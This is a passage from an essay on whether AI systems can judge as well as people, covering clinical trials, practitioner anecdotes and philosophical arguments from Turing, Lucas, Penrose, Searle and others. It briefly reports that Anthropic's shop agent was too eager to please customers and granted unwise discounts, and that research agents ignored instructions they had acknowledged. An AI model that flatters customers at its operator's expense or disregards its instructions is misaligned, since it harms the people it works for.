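Doctors also make decisions in stages, as test results arrive and patients respond or fail to respond. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of such decisions with 92 practising doctors. Each doctor worked through five written cases drawn from real patients, receiving new information at each stage and deciding what to do next. All of them could use their usual sources, and some could also use GPT-4. Graders scored the answers against criteria that experts had written.

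Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and spent about two minutes longer on each case. GPT-4 alone scored about the same as the doctors who used it, with an estimated difference of 0.9 points in its favour (95% confidence interval: 7.2 points lower to 9 points higher). The trial found no evidence that the doctors improved on GPT-4's own answers, but it was too small to rule out a useful improvement.

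That trial used a model from 2023. More recent work on AMIE, Google's system for medical conversations, suggests the same. Air Street Press' *Accelerating science and medicine with collaborative agents*, which relays the account of AMIE's developers, reports that the system matched or beat doctors on both diagnosis and rapport in simulated consultations with actors.

In both cases, the test's designers decided what information would be available. A real patient may forget to mention a medicine, or stop taking a new one because it makes her sick. These tests also ended before anyone could see whether a treatment worked. They are good evidence that an LLM can choose a sensible treatment from the facts it is given, but weak evidence about whether it could look after someone for a year.

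### Practitioners' stories and companies' trials

People who make decisions for a living often say that AI lacks judgement. In *AI may transform business, but human judgment still guides decisions*, Blair Effron gives two examples from his work advising companies. In the first, a client had to sell part of its business. An AI-assisted analysis recommended selling a slow-growing unit close to the company's mission, but Effron thought the client should sell a faster-growing, volatile unit instead. He admits it is too soon to know who was right, so the example can't show that his judgement was better. He was also struck by how certain the AI's answer was, and it is reasonable to worry about whether that certainty was justified.

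In his second example, a board wanted to know how much to offer for another company. An AI model suggested a price that seemed low to Effron because the two chief executives had a fraught relationship. The seller rejected that price and later accepted a higher one. Effron concludes that the model "could not account for the interpersonal dynamics", but he doesn't say whether anyone had given the model that information. A rejected offer isn't necessarily a mistake, since a buyer whose first offer is always accepted is probably paying too much. The higher price secured the deal, but only the acquired company's later performance can show whether it was worth paying.

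Even accurate stories can mislead, because people choose which ones to tell. Suppose an adviser and a model disagree about 100 deals, and each turns out to be right about 50. The adviser describes 20 deals where he was right and 2 where the model was right. The model's errors then make up 20 of his 22 stories, or 91%, even though it did as well as he did. He needn't be dishonest to do this, because a deal he saved is more memorable than one where he should have listened to the model, and clients pay him for his judgement.

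In *Contextual Judgement in the Age of AI*, Turekian, Gabel and Martin (2026) draw on careers in diplomacy, university administration and technology. They describe a student who uses AI to plan a vaccination campaign. The plan is logical, but it would almost certainly fail because it ignores power cuts, unreliable refrigeration and public distrust. The example is an illustration rather than a test, and a model given the name of the district might have identified all three problems.

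Their argument about how people learn judgement is harder to dismiss. Junior staff have traditionally learned it by doing routine analysis, being corrected and seeing the results. If AI does that analysis, organisations may end up with fewer people who can tell when it is wrong. An experiment that compares today's experienced professionals with a model can't detect this effect, because those professionals learned their jobs before AI took over this work.

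Companies' trials can be biased in the opposite direction. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can cheaply generate many papers, submit them all to conferences and announce only the acceptances. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one of 20 is accepted is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Conference decisions are also partly luck. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees reached different decisions on roughly a quarter of them.

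Anthropic's shop is an exception to this pattern, because the company published a long list of embarrassing failures. But Anthropic also chose how to interpret them, and after the first phase, in which the shop lost money, the company wrote that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon".

Controlled tests reduce both kinds of selection if the researchers commit themselves beforehand. In the study of new ventures, they did this by registering the models' predictions. Practitioners' stories are still useful for deciding what to test. Effron's second deal, for example, suggests telling the model about the chief executives' relationship and seeing whether its price rises.

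### Judgement, context or tools

An agent may decide badly because it has poor judgement or because it lacks a fact or a tool. One way to tell is to supply what was missing and see whether the decision improves. In the shop, Claudius priced goods much more sensibly once it could see what they had cost and had to check before quoting a price. Missing tools and procedures therefore probably caused much of its early losses, though the change of model may also have helped it improve.

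The onion contract is harder to classify. The agents could search the web, and they cancelled the deal as soon as someone told them about the law. Until then, they had not suspected that an unusual contract might be illegal. Anthropic could require a legal check before every unusual contract, but the agent would still have to recognise which ones were unusual.

Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems came from training models to be helpful, which left Claudius too eager to please its customers. Stronger prompts reduced the unwise discounts. One instruction similarly made agents much more willing to state their doubts, so in both cases the model could do better than it did by default.

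The research agents failed to start again even though they had the tools to do so. They could check the clock and their budgets at any time, and they had read the negative reviews. They could have handed the question to a fresh subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but they rarely did. Some of their other mistakes may be due to missing context. When an agent works for days, its software has to condense earlier text to make room for more, and Kirgis and colleagues think this is why the agents ignored instructions they had acknowledged at the start.

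The researchers disagree about whether the main failure comes from a lack of creativity, poor reasoning, or a tendency to stick to an early conclusion. These explanations suggest different remedies, which nobody has yet compared. Software that forces an agent to restart from time to time might help if the agent sticks to early conclusions, but an agent that lacks ideas would do much the same thing after each restart.

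If the official used an agent to plan for the winter floods, she could guard against the failure without knowing its cause. She could set a date, say 1 December, for someone who had no part in the plan to decide whether to keep it. The agent's own reviewer could list the plan's faults for that person, since the research agents' reviewer was fairly good at finding faults. The agent would then not be the one deciding whether to throw away its own two months of work.

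## The argument that a computer can do whatever a brain does

The research agents' failures are evidence about present systems. The best-known argument that a computer could in principle judge as well as a person starts from the brain.

Ilya Sutskever gave a short version of this argument on 6 June 2025, when the University of Toronto awarded him an honorary degree. He had studied there, co-founded OpenAI, and later started Safe Superintelligence, a company that aims to build AI with superhuman abilities. Shimabukuro (2025) gives extracts from the university's recording. Sutskever predicted that AI would one day do everything people can do because "the brain is a biological computer", and he asked why a digital one couldn't do the same things. He also called current AI "so deficient", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life*. In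 the University of Toronto's *Ilya Sutskever, a leader in AI and its responsible development*, he recalls believing as a teenager that "humans clearly learn, computers clearly don't."

A sceptic won't accept that the brain is a computer, since that is much of what is in dispute. The argument works without that claim:

1. Physical processes in the brain produce human judgement.
2. A computer can simulate those processes as closely as needed.
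3. A system with the same input–output organisation as a brain decides equally well.
4. So some possible computer decides as well as a human.

Two systems have the same input–output organisation if they would respond alike to anything they might see or hear, whatever had happened to them before. If chance affects their responses, the probability of each response must match. The conclusion is about what is possible in principle. It follows from the three premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them.

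### Turing and Chalmers

The mathematician Alan Turing defended a similar conclusion 75 years earlier. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he described a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He asked whether any imaginable computer would do well at it, not whether the computers of his day would.

Turing relied on the fact that one computer can imitate many other machines. His example was a wheel with three positions that clicks forward once a second unless a lever holds it. A table with six entries, one for each combination of wheel position and lever setting, describes everything the wheel can do. A computer that stores the table can imitate the wheel by looking up each move. With enough storage and speed, the same computer could imitate any machine that moves between a finite number of definite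 states, and it would need only a new program for each one. He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view, and he spent much of the article answering objections.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) later argued that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it within centuries, and that the emulation will be at least as intelligent as an average human. By "machine" he meant a system whose parts follow laws and interact in lawful ways. To emulate the brain is to simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. His conclusion is a prediction, so he added an exception for anything that stops people from using their abilities, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build AI. The in-principle claim needs no such exception, because it isn't a prediction that anyone will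 build the machine.

### Whether judgement is physical

Alcohol, anaesthetics and strokes all change people's judgement, which is good evidence that it depends on the brain. Chalmers considers perhaps the most important remaining objection to be that a non-physical mind also affects what the brain does. He has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is not physical, but he sees little evidence that anything non-physical changes what the brain does in a way that a machine couldn't reproduce, though he doesn't regard the question as settled. The weaker view, that non-physical experiences accompany brain activity without affecting it, would not help the sceptic, because people would make the same decisions with or without those experiences.

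Turing thought that telepathy might be a serious problem for his view, because he believed the statistical evidence for it was overwhelming. If people could read minds by some means unknown to physics, a computer might lose the imitation game by guessing playing cards less accurately than a person. Later research has not supported that evidence, but discovering such an ability would count against the premise.

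Another objection in Turing's article is closer to the problem of vague rules. The objection is that people are not machines, because a machine needs a complete set of rules and people don't have one. No set of rules could tell people what to do in every situation. For example, a driver should stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a faulty signal might show both. Stopping may be safest, but it may cause another problem that the rules don't cover either.

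Turing agreed that complete rules of conduct seem impossible, but distinguished them from laws of behaviour. A rule of conduct is an instruction a person can consciously follow, such as "stop at red lights". A law of behaviour is a law of nature that applies to the body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". The official may have no rule for deciding whether a 12% chance of flooding is serious, even though every nerve cell she uses to decide obeys the laws of chemistry. A computer that simulated those cells would not need a definition of "serious" either.

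Nobody has found complete laws of human behaviour, but that is weak evidence that there are none. Turing wrote a small program that answered any sixteen-digit number with another. The program followed exact rules, yet he defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict the next one.

### Whether a computer can simulate a brain

Digital computers move between separate states, but many quantities in the brain vary continuously. A small error in the size of one nerve impulse could lead to a large difference later. Turing argued that a simulation doesn't have to predict exactly what a particular brain will do. He compared the brain to a differential analyser, a calculating machine that worked with continuous quantities and made small errors. If both machines were asked for the value of π, a digital computer could not predict the analyser's exact answer, but it could choose 3.14 most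 of the time and 3.13 or 3.15 less often, making the two hard to tell apart.

The same reply applies to the official. Suppose random variation changes the strength of her nerve signals by about 1%, and a computer rounds each signal to the nearest millionth of its strength. The rounding error is thousands of times smaller than variation that her judgement already tolerates. The simulation might still decide differently from her on a particular night, but she might also have decided differently if one cell had fired a moment later. If both would move the residents on 90 out of 100 such nights, and for similar reasons, the simulation judges as well as she does.

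Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of AI, argued that the brain doesn't work by applying rules to symbols. Chalmers replies that the brain may still be a mechanical system, such as a network of simple units that adjust their connections. LLMs are also networks of simple units, so Dreyfus's objection counts more against programming computers to apply rules to symbols than against computers in general.

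### Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas tried to prove that no machine could equal the human mind. He used a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931 about formal systems. A formal system consists of starting assumptions and mechanical rules for deriving further statements from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. The argument in Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, has these steps:

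1. Suppose that some machine can do everything a human mind can do, including arithmetic.
2. The machine has a limited number of built-in assumptions and kinds of operation. Someone could write these down as a formal system, F, which proves exactly the arithmetical statements that the machine can produce as true.
3. Gödel showed how to construct an arithmetical statement, G, that amounts to "F cannot prove this statement".
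4. If F proved G, it could also prove that this proof exists, which contradicts G. F would then be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it cannot prove G.
5. G amounts to the claim that F cannot prove it, so G is true.
6. The machine cannot produce G as a truth, but a mathematician who follows these steps can see that it is true.
7. The mathematician can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so the machine does not equal her mind. The same argument works against any other machine.

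An engineer could add G to the machine's assumptions, but the improved machine would have a new statement of the same kind that it couldn't prove. A program that kept adding such statements automatically would have one too. Turing had already answered this type of argument by saying that a person who beats one machine has not beaten all machines at once, and that another machine might be cleverer. Lucas replied that he didn't need to beat them all at once, because anyone who claims that the mind is a machine has to say which machine, and he could then find something that machine can't do.

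The disputed step is the sixth. The earlier steps show only that G is true *if F is consistent*, and a machine can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician also has to know that F is consistent. Since F is supposed to describe her own mathematical reasoning, she has to know that her reasoning will never lead to a contradiction. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so if she is such a system, she can't prove hers. Lucas's argument therefore assumes she knows something that his opponent has good reason to say she doesn't know.

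Lucas accepted that people cannot absolutely prove that they are consistent, but he thought they could reasonably assert it. He argued that people contradict themselves by mistake and correct the contradictions they notice. Also, in standard logic any statement can be proved from a contradiction, and people are not willing to believe just anything. He added that people have to assume they are consistent in order to think at all.

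None of this shows that human mathematics is free of hidden contradictions. People may have to assume that they are consistent, but that assumption could still be false. Lucas himself mentioned the early theory of sets, which was rooted in common sense and turned out to be inconsistent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* describes a related error. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody found the mistake in it until 1890.

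Paul Benacerraf also objected that someone must have a full description of F, and understand it, before they can construct G. If F describes everything that human mathematicians can prove, it may be far too complicated to write down. People could then be machines that never find their own G. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help find it. But even if they did, they would still need to know that F was consistent.

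People also have blind spots like the one Lucas found in machines. C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas contradicts himself if he asserts it, but everyone else can see that it is true. It would be odd to conclude that everyone else has a kind of mind Lucas lacked.

Even if Lucas's proof succeeded, most of the argument about judgement would still hold. He allowed that people could build a machine to simulate any *particular* piece of mental behaviour, and denied only that one machine could simulate every piece. He also conceded that the question each machine fails on is "niggling, even trivial". The official doesn't need to recognise the truth of G to decide on an evacuation, so a machine that fails that test might still run the care home as well as she does.

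### Penrose's version

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers (1995) found two separate arguments in the later book, *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and considered the second much more interesting.

In that argument, a mathematician supposes that a formal system F captures all her reasoning and that her reasoning is sound, meaning it proves only true statements. She then adds the assumption "I am F" to the system and calls the result F′. If her reasoning is sound and the assumption is correct, F′ is sound too, so she knows the Gödel statement for F′ is true. But F′ cannot prove that statement. Since F′ consists of F and the assumption she is making, it should be able to prove whatever she can. This is a contradiction, so Penrose concluded that no formal system captures her reasoning.

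The contradiction could equally show that she was wrong to think she knew her reasoning was sound. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chalmers considers this assumption the argument's weakest point and tries to show that knowing one's own reasoning is sound leads to a contradiction by itself. Penrose replied that he was relying only on what mathematicians regard as "unassailably" true, and that they can correct the mistakes they make elsewhere. The computer scientist Drew McDermott found this too vague, and it is hard to see how anyone could identify the unassailable beliefs without already knowing which ones were true.

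Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He said that either the human mind far surpasses every finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable. Lucas thought that Gödel believed the first, but the theorem is compatible with both.

### Quantum processes in the brain

Penrose (1990) holds that mental states depend on the same physical laws as inanimate objects, but he thinks a computer cannot calculate everything those laws produce. He therefore accepts that judgement is physical but rejects the premise about simulation. *Shadows of the Mind*, a review of his second book in the London Review of Books, explains that in his view a computer could not even imitate the brain's outward responses.

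Stuart Hameroff, an American anaesthetist, proposed that the necessary physics might happen in microtubules, tiny protein tubes that help give nerve cells their shape. In quantum theory, very small systems can be in a combination of several states at once. Hameroff and Penrose argued that when such a combination in the microtubules collapses into one definite state, it gives rise to a moment of conscious experience.

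Even if the brain does use quantum processes, an ordinary computer can simulate them when they follow standard quantum theory. However, to describe a system of *n* parts with two states each, the computer generally has to keep track of 2*ⁿ* numbers. That is 8 numbers for 3 parts, about 10¹⁵ for 50 parts, and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 parts, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Exact simulation by this method is therefore intractable for large systems, but the argument requires only that simulation be possible in principle. A quantum computer, whose own parts can be in combinations of states, could run the simulation with far fewer resources.

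This reply doesn't fully answer Penrose and Hameroff, because they think standard quantum theory is incomplete. On their view, quantum collapse follows a law that no computation can reproduce. If that law exists and affects people's decisions, the premise about simulation is false. But as Chalmers and McDermott both point out, the main reason to believe in the law is the argument from Gödel's theorem. That argument relies on an assumption about human consistency that nobody can establish. *A Note on the Lucas Argument* dismisses Lucas's version of the Gödel argument and treats the idea of a quantum brain as a completely separate issue, in which case the idea would need its own evidence.

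Stanley Klein raised physical objections. He argued that the brain is too warm and its proteins too floppy for quantum effects to show up easily in nerve cell activity. He noted that Penrose accepts that nerve cells fire according to non-quantum physics. Penrose suggests that microtubules change the strength of the connections between cells, but Klein found no description of a change that ordinary chemistry couldn't also produce. If Klein is right, a simulation could leave out the quantum details without making worse decisions.

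Chalmers adds that engineers might build a device that used whatever special physics the brain uses. Such a device would not be a computer in the usual sense, so the conclusion as stated here would be false. But a sceptic who thought no artificial system could ever make judgements would also be wrong.

### Simulating a mind and having one

The philosopher John Searle supposed that a computer could simulate the brain, but denied that the simulation would therefore have a mind. In a 1980 article, he imagined himself in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. By following the rules, he returns answers as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. He thought there would still be no understanding if the man in the room instead operated water pipes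 and valves that copied every nerve signal in a Chinese speaker's brain.

Searle saw no reason why a simulated mind should understand anything, since a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. The comparison is less convincing for decisions, because a decision can be useful whatever produced it. A simulated pocket calculator, for example, gives real answers. Similarly, if a flood threatens the care home and a simulation of the official concludes that the residents on the ground floor should leave first, a real driver can collect them.

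Many critics reply that the whole system of man, rulebook and room might understand Chinese even if the man doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head, and would still not understand. Philosophers still disagree about this, but the premise about deciding well doesn't depend on who is right, because Searle assumes that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. His argument is about whether the system understands, and it gives no reason to expect worse decisions.

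Turing had answered an earlier version of this objection. The brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that no machine could equal the brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it had felt, and know that it had written it. Turing imagined an examiner asking the machine why its poem compared someone to a summer's day rather than a winter's day. The machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. When the examiner mentions Christmas, it explains that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Teachers use oral exams like this to check whether a student understands something or has only memorised it. Turing thought that anyone who rejected such evidence from a machine would have trouble explaining why they accepted it from other people.

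The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that would pass Turing's test without reasoning. It stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a limited length and looks up the right one. Nobody could build it, because with a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10⁸⁰ possible strings of just 20 words. But if it existed and its stored replies were as good as the official's, it would give equally good advice.

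It would not be wise, however, if wisdom includes the ability to choose and check one's own methods, because whoever filled in the replies would have done that. Matching inputs and outputs is enough for good decisions but not for wisdom in this sense. A detailed simulation of the brain would do better, because it would also copy the steps between input and output, such as noticing that a probability is missing and deciding to phone the river authority. Chalmers argues that a system with the same internal computational structure as a brain would also be conscious and understand things. That claim is much more controversial, and the conclusion about decisions doesn't require it.

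The premise also requires the two systems to respond alike in every situation, and no test can establish that. An LLM might agree with the official on a thousand test cases and make a disastrous choice on the next. A developer would have reason to expect agreement in untested cases if they had copied all the relevant processes in the official's brain, but not if they had only trained a model to give similar answers.

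### Whether good decisions need emotion

Some of the best evidence that reasoning is not enough for judgement comes from people with brain damage. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient he called Elliot, who had lost part of his frontal lobes in surgery to remove a tumour. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests. But he could spend an afternoon deciding how to sort some documents, and he lost his job, then lost his savings in a bad business venture. He described all this calmly, and told Damasio that subjects which had once moved him no longer did. In the laboratory he could list many sensible ways to handle a social problem, but after one such session he remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do.

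Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues designed a card game to study the problem. Players choose cards from four decks. In two of the decks, each card pays $100, but occasional penalties total $1,250 for every ten cards, so a player loses $250 for every ten cards drawn. In the other two, each card pays $50, but the penalties total $250, so a player gains $250. Healthy people gradually moved to the decks with the smaller payments, while patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes kept returning to the losing decks. The healthy players also began to sweat slightly before they reached for a losing deck, but the patients did not.

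Damasio proposes that past experiences attach bodily feelings to options. A bad feeling steers a person away from an option before she has worked out what is wrong with it, which leaves fewer options to think about. Without these feelings, a patient can describe every option and still be unable to choose.

The card game is weaker evidence for this than it first appeared. In the original card order, the losing decks look better at the start because their big penalties come later. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) rearranged the cards to remove this early advantage, and similar patients then chose about as well as healthy people. Patients may have done badly in the original game because they had trouble changing a preference they had already learned, rather than because they lacked a feeling of danger. Elliot's troubles in everyday life are harder to explain this way, but a single case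 can't show which of his losses caused them.

Even if Damasio is right, his patients had lost both the feeling and its function in decisions, so the evidence can't show which loss mattered. In the card game, at least, a simple program could perform that function. It could keep a running average for each deck, find that the bad decks lose $25 a card and the good ones gain $25, and switch to the good ones. Turing described a similar learning machine, which would repeat actions that led to a reward signal and avoid those that led to a punishment signal. He pointed out that his definitions of these signals don't assume the machine has feelings.

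In ordinary life, emotion also draws attention to one line in a long file, makes some options seem not worth considering, and ends deliberation. Damasio described another patient who spent nearly half an hour choosing between two dates for his next appointment. When Damasio suggested the second date, the patient accepted at once. A machine would need a way to judge when more thought is no longer worthwhile. Current agents don't always have a good one, and the research agents stopped exploring too early.

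A sceptic could insist that only felt emotion can do all this properly. Suppose fear makes the official check the road a second time. If the fear acts through her nerve cells and hormones, a simulation that includes them will also check again, whether or not it feels anything. A sceptic who says the fear acts non-physically is rejecting the premise that physical processes produce judgement. Damasio's evidence doesn't support that view, because it shows that brain damage can change both emotion and judgement. It does suggest that a simulation of deliberate reasoning alone would choose badly, and that a simulation might have to include signals from the heart and gut as well as the brain.

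### What the conclusion leaves open

People who accept much the same argument disagree widely about dates. Sutskever suggested that AI might do everything people can do in three, five or perhaps ten years. In 2010, Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. Turing expected that by about 2000 a computer would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would correctly identify it no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. Each added his own guesses about technology to the argument. Sutskever asked why a computer *couldn't* do what a brain does, but his prediction that AI *will* do it also assumes that people will find out how.

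The argument also doesn't favour present methods. An LLM is not a simulation of a brain, and even if a program that judges well exists, training on text may not find it. The Decoder reports that Sutskever himself indicated in late 2024 that the established way of scaling up AI had reached its limits and the field needed new approaches. Chalmers doubted that anyone would succeed by writing the program directly, but did not rule out brain emulation, artificial evolution or machine learning.

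The conclusion also sets no limit on the time or computing power a simulation may need. It would be true even if a computer took a million years to simulate one evening of the official's thinking, which would be too late to help with the river. Searle could accept the conclusion and still maintain that the computer understood and felt nothing.

Finally, a computer that decides only as well as a human will also make human mistakes. If the official gives too little weight to deaths on the bus because nobody would blame her for them, a faithful simulation of her will do the same. Engineers might then try to make the simulation more intelligent, but it is not obvious that this would make it wiser. Chalmers notes that intelligence, depending on how one measures it, might correlate closely with the ability to calculate and less closely with wisdom.

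## Whether such a machine could be built

A program that judges as well as a person could exist without anyone being able to find it. Suppose it were only 1,000 binary digits long. It would be one of about 10³⁰¹ possible strings of that length. A computer that had tested a billion billion strings every second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10³⁶ of them.

In practice, developers start with a network whose settings are random, and training changes those settings little by little in whatever direction reduces the network's errors. This process tries only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, and it may still miss the right program. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) cites the philosopher Jerry Fodor to make the point that something possible in principle may be impossible in practice.

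### A proof about learning from behaviour

Van Rooij and colleagues accept for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation, but they claim to have proved that building a machine with human-like thought is still intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many error-free examples of human behaviour as the work requires. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Ingenia may use any learning method, including those not yet invented, to produce a program that behaves like a person. The program must not exceed a set length.

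The standard for success is very low. Suppose a situation allows 100 actions, 5 of which a person might take. A program that picks at random does something human-like 5% of the time. Ingenia's program has to beat this by at least 1/*nᵈ*, where *n* is the number of binary digits needed to describe a situation and *d* is a fixed number. If *n* is 1,000 and *d* is 1, a score of 5.1% is enough. The method is also allowed to fail on most attempts, provided its chance of success isn't negligible.

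The proof compares this task, which the paper calls AI-by-Learning, with a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver sees strings of digits, each labelled 0 or 1, and knows that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to work out which. The two cases could hardly be more different, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that telling them apart is intractable. The proof then has these steps:

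1. Suppose some method solves AI-by-Learning quickly.
2. Give it the strings and labels from Perfect-vs-Chance, as if each string were a situation and each label a person's response.
3. Run the method many times and test the resulting programs on new strings.
4. If a perfect program exists, at least one of these programs will very probably beat a coin toss by a clear margin. If no short program can beat a coin toss, none of them will.
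5. The best score therefore reveals which case is true, so the method also solves Perfect-vs-Chance quickly.
6. Since nothing can do that, no method solves AI-by-Learning quickly.

"Intractable" here means NP-hard. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would lead to fast methods for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. According to Quanta Magazine (2023), such methods would solve enormous sudoku puzzles, break the best encryption and automate mathematical proofs. Most computer scientists believe that no such methods exist, but this was still a conjecture in June 2026 (blog post, *Respect the P v NP Problem*). The theorem assumes a version of the conjecture that also covers methods using randomness, an assumption few critics would object to.

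Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which seems human in casual tests but goes wrong in exponentially many situations. They add that building the mind in pieces wouldn't avoid this problem, because a quick way to build and join the pieces would be a quick way to build the whole, which they argue is impossible.

### Whether human behaviour is that hard to learn

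The strings in the second step need not have anything to do with people. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) argues that the proof fails here. The proof shows that no method can learn from every possible set of data, but Ingenia needs a method that works on human data, which are highly structured. For example, a person's chess moves follow the rules of chess.

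Guerzhoy points out that the mathematics does not refer to human thought, so the same proof would show that recognising the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, is intractable too. A neural network learned to do this well in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

A simpler comparison is finding the shortest route for a carer visiting every room in the care home. No known method does this quickly for every possible layout as the number of rooms grows. But if all the rooms are on one corridor, the carer can walk from one end to the other.

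Some data are unlearnable. If the official wrote her decisions in an unbreakable code and kept the key secret, no machine could learn to predict the coded text from examples. To repair the proof, someone would have to show that ordinary human judgement contains something important that is similarly hard to learn.

Van Rooij and colleagues' paper came out before Guerzhoy's, but it contains two possible answers to him. The first is that the data are not completely arbitrary, because a fast process has to generate them. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction is much too weak, because many fast processes generate data unlike anything people do. The second is that Ingenia's perfect data and low standard make the task easier than any real engineer's, so the real task must be at least as hard. Guerzhoy accepts that these conditions make the task easier in some ways. But the method must also cope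 with data that no human would produce, which makes the task harder, so the proof doesn't show that the real task is at least as hard.

Van Rooij's earlier work suggests a similar criticism. In *Theory Before the Test*, van Rooij and Baggio (2021) explain that when a theory gives an animal an intractable task, such as choosing among any number of feeding sites, the theory is probably missing a constraint. Limiting the animal to five sites makes the task tractable. By the same reasoning, AI-by-Learning may be intractable because its description of human behaviour leaves out too much. According to a report in *Neerlandistiek* (2024) of a talk by van Rooij, the theorem holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models", but engineers make such assumptions whenever they choose a design that suits their data.

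LLMs' performance is also hard to reconcile with van Rooij and colleagues' claim that existing systems fail to meet even Ingenia's low standard. In Block's example, there are 10⁸⁰ strings of 20 words. Even if a billion billion of them were sensible answers to a question, a random reply would be sensible only once in 10⁶² attempts. LLMs give sensible answers to ordinary questions most of the time. If such questions made up just 1% of the situations people face, and an LLM guessed at random in all the others, it would still beat chance easily.

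This doesn't refute the theorem, which is about how the difficulty grows as situations become more complex without limit. But people don't face situations of unlimited complexity either.

Even if the proof were repaired, it would rule out only building such a machine by learning from examples of human behaviour. An engineer who copied a brain would have information about its cells that Ingenia lacks. The theorem is also about imitating people, whereas the official wants good decisions, whether or not a person would have made them. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* (Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues, 2021) criticises treating human-like intelligence as the gold standard for AI.

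### Evolution and children

Evolution produced human minds with finite resources. That doesn't contradict the theorem, because evolution had no examples of human behaviour to match and kept whatever survived and reproduced. But evolution shows that learning from behaviour isn't the only way to produce a human mind.

Three of the researchers who proved the theorem had already warned against treating evolution as an easy answer to intractability. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) examines three theories on which people think quickly because evolution gave them suitable shortcuts or specialised mental parts. It concludes that each theory only moves the problem to evolution, which would have had to find those shortcuts or parts.

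A forum post, *Computation complexity of AGI design*, suggests that evolution may have produced intelligence through extraordinary luck. Nobody would be around to wonder about this on planets where evolution failed, so its success here may reveal little about how hard the task is. But engineers have an advantage over evolution because they can study a finished brain.

Children are a harder case for the view that learning from behaviour can't work. A child learns to act like the people around her from a few years of examples, using a brain of limited size. Like Ingenia, she couldn't learn from arbitrary data, so she must start with tendencies that suit human data, called inductive biases.

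Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to supply those biases and that engineers don't have them. A child does learn language from far fewer words than an LLM, something like 100 million by her early teens compared with trillions. But with this reply they could no longer claim a proof, because the obstacle would then be finding a good starting point. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) proposes that engineers build more of this structure into neural networks, or let networks acquire it from related tasks. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find biases good enough for human-level AI, and denies only that anyone has proved this.

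### Which facts matter

Learning also depends on picking out the facts relevant to a decision. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes encountered a narrow form of this problem while describing actions in formal logic. If a program contains only the rule that moving a resident changes her location, it can't infer that her name, her prescriptions and the colour of her curtains stay the same. Someone has to add that too. With 20 kinds of action and 100 facts, a programmer might have to write nearly 2,000 statements about what does not change. McCarthy and Hayes called this the frame problem, and logicians later found compact ways to state that whatever an action doesn't affect stays the same.

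Philosophers use the same name for the wider problem of telling which facts matter without examining them all. The official knows countless facts about the home, and almost any of them could matter tonight. Even the phase of the moon matters if the river is tidal, and the lift matters because its motor is in the basement, which floods first. Checking every fact would take all night, and a rule for skipping the irrelevant ones wouldn't help if she had to examine each fact to apply it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined a time bomb going off while a robot was still listing things it could safely ignore.

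People somehow work out what is relevant in a situation, which the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke called "relevance realization" in earlier work. In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl, Vervaeke and colleagues (2024) argue that no algorithm can do this fully. They use Savage's term "small world" for a setting in which every problem is already well defined. They argue that algorithms operate only in small worlds, while organisms live in a large world where many problems are not well defined.

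They argue that nobody can list in advance all the features that might matter in a large world, and that the relevant ones share no property that a program could use to find them. A program could search for the right features, but it would first have to decide where to search. That decision is another search problem, which needs limits of its own, and so on without end. Rules of thumb don't stop the regress, because someone has to recognise which rule suits the situation. So an algorithm always works inside a frame that people have supplied, even if only indirectly through training.

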